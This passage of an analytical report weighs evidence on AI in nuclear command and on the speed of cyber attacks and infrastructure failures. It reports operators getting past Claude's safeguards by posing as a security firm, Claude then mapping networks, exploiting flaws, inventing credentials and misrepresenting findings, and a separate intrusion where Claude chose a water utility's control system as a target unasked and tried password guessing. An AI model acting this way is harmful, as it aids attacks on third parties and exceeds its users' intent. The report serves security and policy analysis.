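The public evidence is strongest on official requests and long-standing automation, and weakest on how well the systems work. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that much of the American nuclear command system is too old to support AI in operations soon, which gives officials time to decide where they want it.

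### Russia and China

The best-known automated nuclear system is the Soviet Perimetr, sometimes called the Dead Hand. Once switched on, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions were met. According to Long, Soviet leaders chose automation because they had no clear line of succession and did not trust military commanders with advance authority to launch.

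Such a system could, in principle, let a leader wait out an alarm, because retaliation would not depend on the leader surviving. But everyone would be relying on the conditions programmed into it. Perimetr is evidence that a government might accept automation in nuclear command, though it does not show that Russia has since added machine learning.

There is even less public information about China. Working from what little there was, experts at the 2025 workshop mostly thought that China was moving towards "intelligent warfare" under increasingly centralized command, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also discussed how AI might make it easier for the United States to find China's mobile missile launchers, but might also help China track the American sensors searching for them and hide the launchers.

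Saltini tried to fill such gaps by commissioning reviews of Chinese, Russian, French and British writing on the subject, followed by two workshops. Experts from all five officially recognized nuclear-weapon states took part in the second. Saltini concludes that all five see value in AI for detecting threats earlier, understanding events better and supporting decisions. This is useful evidence of interest, but it does not show what any of them has installed.

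Participants in 2025 worried that this uncertainty would lead governments to assume the worst, for example that a rival had connected its warning system to an automatic launch. A government that believed this might rush to strike first even if no such connection existed.

### Where the experts disagree

Experts agree that maintenance carries little risk and that AI should not decide to launch. They disagree about much of what lies between.

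| Use | Participants, 2025 | Participants, 2026 | Long, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Low stakes with rule-based software | Might raise the risk of accidental error | False-alarm risk "likely modest" |
| Planning | Higher risk | No ranking reported | Less risky |
| Advice to leaders | Higher risk | Potentially extreme risk | Risk grows as software does more |

The disagreement over planning may be partly about timing. Staff can spend months checking a plan drafted in peacetime but may have only minutes to check one drafted in a crisis. The 2025 participants also worried that planning software, which needs accurate data on an adversary's capabilities, might get theories or biased information instead.

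Participants in 2026 recommended asking about specific uses instead of debating whether AI is good or bad for nuclear stability. In its list of policy options, the Federation of American Scientists also warns of function creep, in which staff adopt a tool for a harmless job and gradually start using it for a more sensitive one. A program that people checked carefully in peacetime could therefore end up being used in a crisis, when nobody has time to check it.

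### Would leaders get more time?

Supporters of AI in nuclear command mostly expect it to provide better information. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, calls the idea of keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether "profoundly wrong" and wants AI everywhere except in the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, suggests that faster detection might give a president more time to choose between attacking at once, riding out the attack and doing something else.

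Strategic Command, by contrast, said in its 2025 statement that AI will "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Accelerating a decision does not necessarily give the leader longer to make it. If software saves four minutes and the staff finish four minutes sooner, nobody has deliberated any longer.

Peters, at the Heritage Foundation, does not argue that AI would lengthen decision time either, and he quotes Shanahan's warning against accelerating nuclear decisions. The two sides therefore disagree less about speed than about whether leaders should trust the software.

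Sceptics fear that AI would shorten deliberation even if it gave leaders more time. Some participants in the 2025 workshop thought AI analysis might encourage faster decisions. At the 2026 roundtable, a panelist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

Shanahan emphasizes that one flawed model could create false confidence by feeding errors into several connected systems, so that reports that seem to confirm each other all share the same mistake. Language models used outside nuclear command could also influence assessments that later reach nuclear planners. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options, because there may be no time to ask during a crisis.

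Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, goes further in a paper for the 2025 workshop and thinks there would probably not be enough time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently while missiles were in flight. This claim is too sweeping for some kinds of warning. In November 1979, officers exposed a false attack in under six minutes because they could consult independent sensors. The claim is much more convincing for a conclusion such as "the enemy intends to attack", which no sensor can confirm.

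The dispute about time therefore depends on how staffs would use the minutes they saved, which exercises could measure. Participants in 2025 also noted that governments can create decision time without AI. If a country can absorb an attack and still retaliate, its leader may gain hours, compared with the four minutes that instant warning software would gain in the example above.

### How fast AI is entering nuclear command

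Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear AI work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of command systems.

This conflicts with the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, which describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command. Both accounts could be partly right if the militaries are racing mostly on the conventional side. But slow adoption inside nuclear command is only partly reassuring. If AI spreads fastest through ordinary intelligence and planning, the indirect route that worries Shanahan becomes more important, and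 rules written only for nuclear systems would not cover it.

Horowitz (2026) describes the evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems as "nascent" at best. He also suggests that the risks of AI may make leaders more careful about where they use it. The Pentagon's current priorities could reflect that caution, but they could also reflect a lack of money, old equipment or more urgent work elsewhere.

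### How much weight the expert evidence can bear

The two American workshops brought together 30 people in 2025 and more than 60 in 2026. The organizers chose the participants, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for both events. The reports use phrases such as "some attendees" instead of vote counts, so readers cannot tell how many participants held a given view. Such workshops are useful for identifying ways a system could fail, but they cannot show how often those failures would occur.

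Surveys can show how many people hold a view, but only if the question is specific enough. "Does AI raise the risk of nuclear war?" would combine views on repair software with views on an automatic launch system. The survey of British members of parliament described earlier asked more narrowly whether automated nuclear threats are credible and make people back down. Schwartz and Horowitz, who designed it, have since argued in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. This evidence concerns bargaining and does not provide an estimate of the chance of an accident.

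Researchers could survey serving warning officers about time pressure by showing them an alarm and telling half of them that a machine-learning program had assessed it. They would then ask what each officer would check before reporting the alarm and how long that would take. The answers would still be predictions, but they would come from people who do the job.

Agreement among the experts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them rely on the same few sources. Mishra and Reiner, Shanahan, and Peters all quote the same 2025 testimony by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, so their quotations count as one piece of evidence about what the command plans to do. A background paper for the 2025 workshop draws on a 2021 study from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a 2023 study from the Institute for Security and Technology, both of which Mishra and Reiner also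 cite. Shanahan and the workshop paper both cite Scharre and Depp's 2024 article.

Former officials can add independent information because they have seen systems and procedures that outside researchers have not. But few people know both AI and nuclear operations well. Vaddi says on ChinaTalk that he and many other nuclear specialists now studying the subject cannot keep up with McGuire on what AI can do for nuclear work. Participants in the 2026 roundtable said that AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in a crisis.

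## Incident data on the speed of cyber attack and defence

Security companies investigate many break-ins each year and reconstruct the timeline of each one, so there is far more timing data for cyber operations than for nuclear command. Their figures cover how soon attackers use a new software flaw, how soon organizations fix it, and how quickly an intruder reaches a second machine (the breakout time) or steals data.

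AI speeds up some steps of cyber attack and defence more than others. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation by the US science academies, lists reconnaissance, searching for flaws and deceiving employees as steps that AI can speed up for attackers. It is harder to speed up defenders' work of checking alerts, coordinating several teams and installing patches without breaking anything. According to the report, AI is expected to favour attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders later, but there is no widely accepted way to measure what it adds to either side.

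### From flaw to attack

Google's threat researchers measure time to exploit from the day a patch comes out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average was 63 days in 2018. By 2025 it had fallen to about −7 days, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the annual report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The average is negative because attackers sometimes use a flaw before its maker has a patch.

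A few extreme cases can pull such an average down far. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after their patches came out and one flaw 97 days before its patch, the average would be −7 days, although nine of the ten patches came out in time. Kutscher says that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists, but the average alone cannot show how often.

CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells security software, measures how soon attackers exploit a flaw after working exploit code is published. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it saw of such flaws came within 48 hours of publication. This figure is a share of attacks, not of flaws. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) also reports that CrowdStrike's count now includes automated attacks, which earlier editions left out. Automated attacks are probably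 faster, so the new figure is not comparable with older ones.

Organizations are taking longer to patch software flaws. Verizon's annual study found that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 13,000 organizations in the sample had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. The median organization had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*.

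If attackers start using a flaw after two days and an organization needs 43 days to patch it, the organization's slack is −41 days. But it may not be attacked during those 41 days, and it can sometimes protect itself by disconnecting the vulnerable machine.

### From entry to theft

CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminal intrusions was 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in February that the average for 2025 was 29 minutes and that the fastest case took 27 seconds. The company describes the latest change as a 65% increase in speed, which equals a 40% fall in breakout time.

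Suppose an analyst takes 20 minutes to get to an alert, 15 to check it and five to isolate the machine. The analyst would finish 58 minutes before an intruder who needs 98 minutes, but 11 minutes after one who needs 29. Software that isolates the machine at once would leave time to spare even against the faster intruder, and an analyst could reconnect the machine later if the alarm was false.

Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measures how long intruders take to start removing data. The company's *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives 72 minutes for "the fastest cases". KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached this stage in 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, but gives no figure for the other three-quarters.

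| Interval | Who measured it, and in what | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to exploitation, average | Google, exploited flaws | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Detection of a flaw to full repair, median | Verizon, 13,000 organizations | 32 days | 43 days |
| Entry to second machine, average | CrowdStrike, criminal intrusions | 98 minutes (2021) | 29 minutes (2025) |
| Entry to data theft, fastest quarter | Unit 42, over 750 major incidents | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
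| First intruder to second criminal group, median | Mandiant, its own investigations | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) |
| Entry to discovery, median | Mandiant, its own investigations | 11 days (2024) | 14 days (2025) |

The measure in the last row rose while the other measures of intrusion fell. Mandiant attributes the rise to intruders getting better at evading defences. In cases of espionage and of North Koreans hired as remote IT workers, the median was 122 days. Unlike thieves who expect to be caught and so have good reason to hurry, spies may prefer to move slowly and stay hidden.

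### How much of the fall is due to AI

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both credit AI with making attackers faster, and both sell products that they say can keep up. They give examples, such as a criminal group that used AI-written scripts to steal credentials more quickly. Neither company's announcement compares the speed of intruders who used AI with that of intruders who did not.

Breakout times were already falling before chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022. From 2021 to 2024 they fell by about 21% a year. At that rate, the average for 2025 would have been 38 minutes, so the earlier trend would account for about ten of the 19 minutes by which it fell. Practice and better criminal tools contributed to that trend, and AI may have too.

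Stolen credentials also save attackers time, because an intruder who logs in as an employee does not have to break in. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in identity and access played a material part in nearly 90% of its investigations. CrowdStrike describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group tricks employees over the telephone, which works with or without AI.

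Mandiant's figure fell from eight hours to 22 seconds because criminal groups changed how they work together. One group often breaks in and hands its access to another, which then demands a ransom. The first group now increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures. Mandiant also sells security services and could gain from talking up AI, which makes this conclusion more persuasive.

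Better defence could shorten the average breakout time even if attackers became no faster, because the average includes only intruders who reach a second machine. If five intruders take 20 minutes to do so and five take 100, the average is an hour. If defenders then learn to catch everyone who is still on the first machine after an hour, the average drops to 20 minutes. The published averages do not distinguish this effect from a real increase in attackers' speed.

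Most of these data also come from 2025 or earlier. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI for the growth in attacks through software flaws, but expected newer models to make the problem worse. Two cases better show what AI itself can do.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases.

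Human operators chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude one small task at a time. They got around Claude's safeguards partly by telling it that it was running legitimate tests for a security company. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from searching to attacking. In Anthropic's illustration of that step, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator reviewed the results for two to ten minutes.

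The 80–90% figure is a measure of the share of work, not of speed. If it were a share of the time, and AI did its part instantly, the operation would be five to ten times faster. Claude also invented credentials that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, which slowed the operators down because they had to check its results.

Outside researchers could not verify much of this because Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders. Anthropic also sells the model involved and argued in the same report that defenders need such models. However, it had logs of what the operators asked Claude to do, which are better evidence of AI's role than investigators usually get from a victim's network.

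The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tests what AI models can do without a human operator. It built a simulated company network in which a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Later models may well do better. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the result does not show how fast the model could get through a network with an alert security team.

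### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2024 researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but the maintainers did not fix them because nobody could exploit them. Two years later the security firm Calif built working attacks with help from AI. Defenders had those two years to fix the bugs, but did not use them because the bugs had not seemed urgent.

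Calif told the PHP Foundation, which supports the software's development, and they spent months secretly getting fixes to the largest web hosts. The public patches came out on 21 October. Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and may exploit it before operators install the fix. Many operators acted without waiting to see whether this would happen. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that operators around the world took sites offline, and that government agencies and media organizations were among those responding. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that limited access.

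Amazon saw the first attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), although OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Whittaker suggests that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Attackers soon made millions of attempts (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*), but that figure does not show how many succeeded.

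By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote in the second week that, as far as he could tell, none of the publicly available exploits worked. Real victims had emerged by 28 October, when Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and had targets in four countries.

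Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. The lack of a mass attack does not show that it was, since the secret patching, the shutdowns and the difficulty of the exploit may all have helped to prevent one. A shutdown also does little harm and is easy to reverse. If a takeover would do 50 times as much harm as a day offline, then by the threshold formula for striking first, closing the site is worthwhile once the chance of a takeover that day exceeds about 2%. A government deciding whether to bomb someone risks much greater harm if it makes the wrong choice.

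Whittaker thinks the secret disclosure worked, but also that defenders were lucky the flaws were so hard to exploit. Defenders had months to prepare only because the researchers who found the flaws reported them. If an attacker's AI had found the exploit first, defenders might have had no warning.

### What AI does for defenders

AI can write patches quickly. In a competition that the US research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, teams' automated systems searched widely used software for 70 flaws that the organizers had planted. The systems found 54 and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. But Verizon's median of 43 days largely reflects how long organizations take to install patches that already exist. They have to find every affected machine, test the patch and choose when to interrupt service, so writing patches faster saves little of that time.

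Evidence on detection is weaker. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that organizations using security AI and automation extensively identified and contained breaches 80 days faster on average than those using none. However, IBM sells such tools, and organizations that can afford them probably also have more staff and newer computers.

Installing repairs automatically is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers. CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up* reports that Amazon had several outages related to AI-assisted software changes and now requires senior engineers to approve such changes. The article's main source, the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, expects attackers' speed to force defenders to automate repairs sooner than they would like. Booz Allen sells AI security tools, but CyberScoop notes that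 independent experts agree language models have helped attackers.

### Finding out who did it

A security team can isolate a machine without knowing who broke into it, but a government needs to know who was responsible before it retaliates. In a crisis between states, the most important interval is therefore often the time needed to attribute the attack, which is much longer than the time needed to carry out an intrusion.

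| Attack | Start | US government publicly blames a state | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 (North Korea) | 25 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017 (North Korea) | About 7 months |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 (Russia) | Nearly 8 months |
| Viasat satellite network | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022 (Russia) | 75 days |

These delays overstate how long officials went without an answer. Intelligence agencies often reach a conclusion well before their government announces it, and governments may wait for allies or for a convenient moment. Companies can also be faster than governments. For example, a news report linked the firewall break-ins to China a week after the PHP patches came out.

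Officials are most tempted to blame the wrong attacker when the suspicion fits a current crisis. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that Iraq was behind it. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions, which they called Solar Sunrise, to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. They had time to do this because the intruders did little damage and nobody had to respond at once.

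AI could make attribution easier or harder. Investigators can use it to search logs faster, but attackers can use it to write code without the habits that identify a programmer. Anthropic could attribute the 2025 campaign partly because the operators used its service. If they had run an openly available model on their own computers, no company would have had logs of their use.

Leaders could not wait for attribution if a missile warning radar went silent during a crisis. Officers might have only minutes to decide whether the cause was a fault, a spy's mistake or the start of an attack. Faster intrusions would make this more dangerous if they helped attackers reach such systems, but none of the incident data above concerns nuclear warning.

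### Volt Typhoon

Spying and preparing an attack can look the same from inside a network, because both start with gaining access and staying hidden. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, centres *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) on this problem. A state that wants the option of a cyber attack in a future war has to break in during peacetime, and a state that only wants to know its rival's plans may break into the same network.

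In May 2023 Microsoft exposed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls Volt Typhoon. The group had entered communications, transport and other networks in the United States, including Guam, where the US military has important bases. It mostly used stolen credentials and administrative tools already on the machines, which left little for security software to detect. In February 2024 US agencies and their allies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

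The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. They argued that its targets and behaviour did not fit traditional spying, since a water utility holds little valuable intelligence, and that some of the access could lead to operational technology. China denied responsibility. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, and that American participants took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan.

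Volt Typhoon had five years of access, so it did not need a breakout time of 29 minutes. In a crisis, it matters more when defenders discover such access. If US agencies used AI to search thousands of networks during a standoff over Taiwan, they might find dozens of old intrusions in one afternoon, and officials could mistake them for a sudden preparation to attack. Logs might show the true dates, but Kutscher warns that many organizations keep them for only 90 days. If agencies ran the same search in a quiet year, officials would have months to interpret the results.

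### Why cyber operations have rarely led to force

Governments have almost never answered a cyber attack with bombs, despite many opportunities to do so. American officials responded to Volt Typhoon with public warnings and a court-approved operation to remove the group's malware from hundreds of routers. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue that this restraint is typical. Cyber operations take a long time to prepare, their effects are often limited and temporary, and their secrecy lets both governments avoid a public confrontation.

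In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov used data on cyber attacks and violence in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 to test whether the attacks affected the fighting. They found no discernible effect, and the two sides' hackers mostly did not respond to each other. This is evidence against rapid tit-for-tat escalation, though it comes from a war in which both sides were already using force.

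Public opinion may also discourage leaders from retaliating with military force. In survey experiments with Americans, Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found less support for military retaliation after a cyber attack than after a conventional attack with the same effects. A cyber operation can also replace a conventional one. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike on Iran, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

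The clearest exception came a month earlier, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, so the cyber attack did not start the fighting.

The record is a good reason to doubt that faster hacking alone will cause wars. It is weaker evidence about attacks that kill many people or disable military forces during a standoff, because governments have mostly avoided them. It also comes largely from operations planned over months. If AI cuts preparation to days, one of the obstacles that Lonergan and Lonergan describe will shrink, and leaders could order a new attack during the same crisis. The other reasons they give for restraint do not depend on preparation time.

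## Engineering records and incident reports from critical infrastructure

When a fault or an intruder disrupts a power grid, physics largely determines how long operators have to respond. Supply and demand must always match, and a disturbance spreads far faster than a control room can react. Engineers therefore automated the fastest responses long before modern AI. Relays disconnect faulty lines, and generators adjust their output within seconds when the grid's frequency drifts. Most of the times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 North American blackout.

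| Step | Time | Who or what acts | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay disconnects a faulty line | Under 0.1 seconds | Equipment | Very little |
| Grid settles after a disturbance | Up to 30 seconds | Equipment | Very little |
| Software updates its estimate of the grid's condition | Every 5 minutes | Software and engineers | Detecting and diagnosing anomalies |
| Operators make the grid safe against the next failure | 30 minutes allowed | People | Advice on generators and demand |
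| Cuts to planned power transfers take effect | 30–60 minutes | People | Preparing the cuts |
| Crews restore power after a blackout | Hours to days | People | Planning the restart |
| Manufacturer replaces a large transformer | Months or years | Factories and crews | Very little |

AI can help most with the steps in the middle of this table, where people work out what is wrong and what to do. In 2003, operators had little time to spare for these steps. They usually relieved an overloaded line by cutting planned transfers, which could take twice as long as the rules allowed for making the grid safe. Cutting off customers was faster, but operators seldom did it.

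### The 2003 blackout: 88 minutes without alarms

Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. No operator there reported the problem until 15:42. In the meantime, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A relay disconnected a fourth, overloaded line at 16:05:57, and within about seven minutes the blackout had spread across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. It affected about 50 million people, and some parts of the United States had no power for two days, according to the task force's *Interim Report* (2003).

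Without alarms, the operators dismissed correct information from other people. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and saw no problem. AEP called again at 15:19, got the same answer and decided to treat its own readings as a "fluke".

FirstEnergy's computer staff knew the servers had failed. They restarted one at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. Only a full system restart would have brought the alarms back. When the staff discussed this with the operators after 15:42, they decided against it because the grid was already in trouble and the operators would have had even fewer tools during the restart.

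The task force concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have been the only way left to avert the blackout, and that by 15:46 even this might have been too late. With working alarms, the operators would have had about 40 minutes from the first line failure to do it, instead of the about four minutes they had.

The cut would have been about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, while the blackout disconnected 61,800 MW. Counting only megawatts, the cut was worth making once the chance of the full blackout exceeded about 2.4%. But nobody at FirstEnergy knew that such a blackout was possible that afternoon.

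An AI assistant might have connected the telephone calls with the failed servers and falling voltages, but if it had relied on the alarm feed, it would have had nothing to report. A much simpler program could have warned the operators that the alarm software had stopped working, but FirstEnergy did not have one. The rest of the company's system was still collecting mostly valid data.

The regional coordinator, MISO, lost its early-warning software because an analyst turned off the software's automatic schedule to fix an error, then forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch. After further problems, the software was fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

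### The Iberian blackout: a collapse in 24 seconds

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage rose too high. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates in two episodes; operators damp the oscillations, which raises the voltage |
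| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW starts to disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

The cascade depended on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that sustains electric and magnetic fields without delivering useful energy. A surplus raises the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so a plant that disconnected stopped absorbing it. The voltage then rose further, which caused the next plant to disconnect.

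The automatic defences worked as intended, but their designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation. In a shortage, the grid's frequency falls, and disconnecting some customers can keep power on for the rest. This happened in Britain in August 2019, when over a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. But disconnecting customers does not lower excessive voltage, and can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines.

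Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, and had no time to reconnect them. The panel recommends automatic switching, which does not require AI. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the panel's solutions as already deployable.

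AI might have helped more in the ten minutes between the last oscillation and the final rise in voltage. An advisory system that simulated the next few minutes could have suggested connecting more reactors. EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, says in a presentation that the rise was not unexpected, so such a forecast may have been possible. But the voltage was still in the normal range at 12:32, so operators would have had to act on a prediction alone.

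The software would also have lacked important data. According to pv magazine, operators had no real-time data on the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. They also could not monitor most rooftop solar panels, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose. This case fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that data limit the value of prediction.

Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and telephone failures at local grid companies and generators slowed the work. Faster software would not have removed those obstacles, though it might have helped operators choose which regions to reconnect first.

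Neither blackout was an attack, and the inquiries did not attribute either to AI. Operators in Ohio had time to act but did not know they needed to, while in Spain any action had to come before the cascade began.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes most of the attack and was published by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, covers a second heat plant.

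| Target | Damage | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Grid companies lost remote control | The farms kept generating |
| Large heat and power plant, nearly 500,000 customers | Attackers launched data-wiping software and overwrote parts of some server disks | Security software halted the wiper on more than 100 machines |
| Smaller heat and power plant, about 50,000 residents | A steam turbine and water treatment stopped | Staff restarted them before customers lost heat |

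Polish officials have described the danger differently. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister who said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. But CERT Polska found that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilized the grid. The minister may have had the large heat plant in mind, since it serves about that many customers. A loss of heating in that weather would have been serious even without a blackout.

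Defenders at the large plant missed months of opportunities to respond before the wiper ran in December. Intruders had been in the plant's network between March and July, and security software had flagged a likely attempt to steal passwords. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group returned in December. When the wiper ran, the security software detected changes to decoy files and automatically blocked it. The attackers tried a slightly modified version the same day, which also failed.

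At the smaller plant, the turbine stopped at about 7:00 and staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30. They assumed that one of the contractors doing maintenance had made a mistake. But the attackers were still in the network and stayed until about 10:10. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. CERT Polska then needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

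The attackers spent 11 days exploring the Polish plant before they struck, and its staff got the process running again quickly. This is almost the reverse of the imbalance between attack and defence that Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which sells industrial security, describes in Power Magazine as "minutes to exploit, months to recover". Understanding the attack took months. The formal attribution of the wider campaign to Russia's Federal Security Service came only in July 2026, according to The Record.

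AI played at most a small part. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function in a second wiper, partly because it contained comments that a human programmer was unlikely to write. The attackers used that wiper against a manufacturing company, not an energy site. The function overwrote only part of each file, apparently to destroy files faster, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

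Ordinary automation seems to have done more of the damage. At the wind and solar farms, the attack moved through devices in order of network address. If it failed on one device, it did not continue to the next in that part of the network. An AI agent might have looked for another way in, which would be more worrying than extra speed.

### AI finds a water utility's controls

There is better evidence of AI use in an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in January 2026, which was part of a campaign against Mexican government organizations. The security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of material from the campaign, and Dragos, an industrial security company, helped analyse it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work, and that Claude carried out most of the technical steps.

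According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a summary by a security group for water utilities, an attacker used AI to write and refine a 17,000-line program. Claude also identified a system connected to the utility's operational technology (OT) as a valuable target, without being explicitly asked to look for one. It then recommended and ran password-guessing attempts, which all failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker compromised the water controls.

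WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the AI sped up the use of known ways to attack industrial equipment but did not invent new ones. A Dragos analyst told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI had "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment" without specific background on industrial systems. This suggests that AI could shorten the kind of exploration that took 11 days in Poland. But the published accounts do not compare the AI with a human attacker on the same network. Finding the interface was also only a first step, and the attackers in Poland needed detailed knowledge of particular controllers to stop a turbine.

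An AI agent's choice of target may matter more than its speed. If a state used an agent to steal documents, the agent might start trying passwords on a water system that the state never meant to touch. The victim could reasonably conclude that the state was preparing for sabotage, as US agencies did from Volt Typhoon's targets. But the target would be weaker evidence of the state's intent when an agent could have chosen it on its own.

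### When isolating equipment causes the outage

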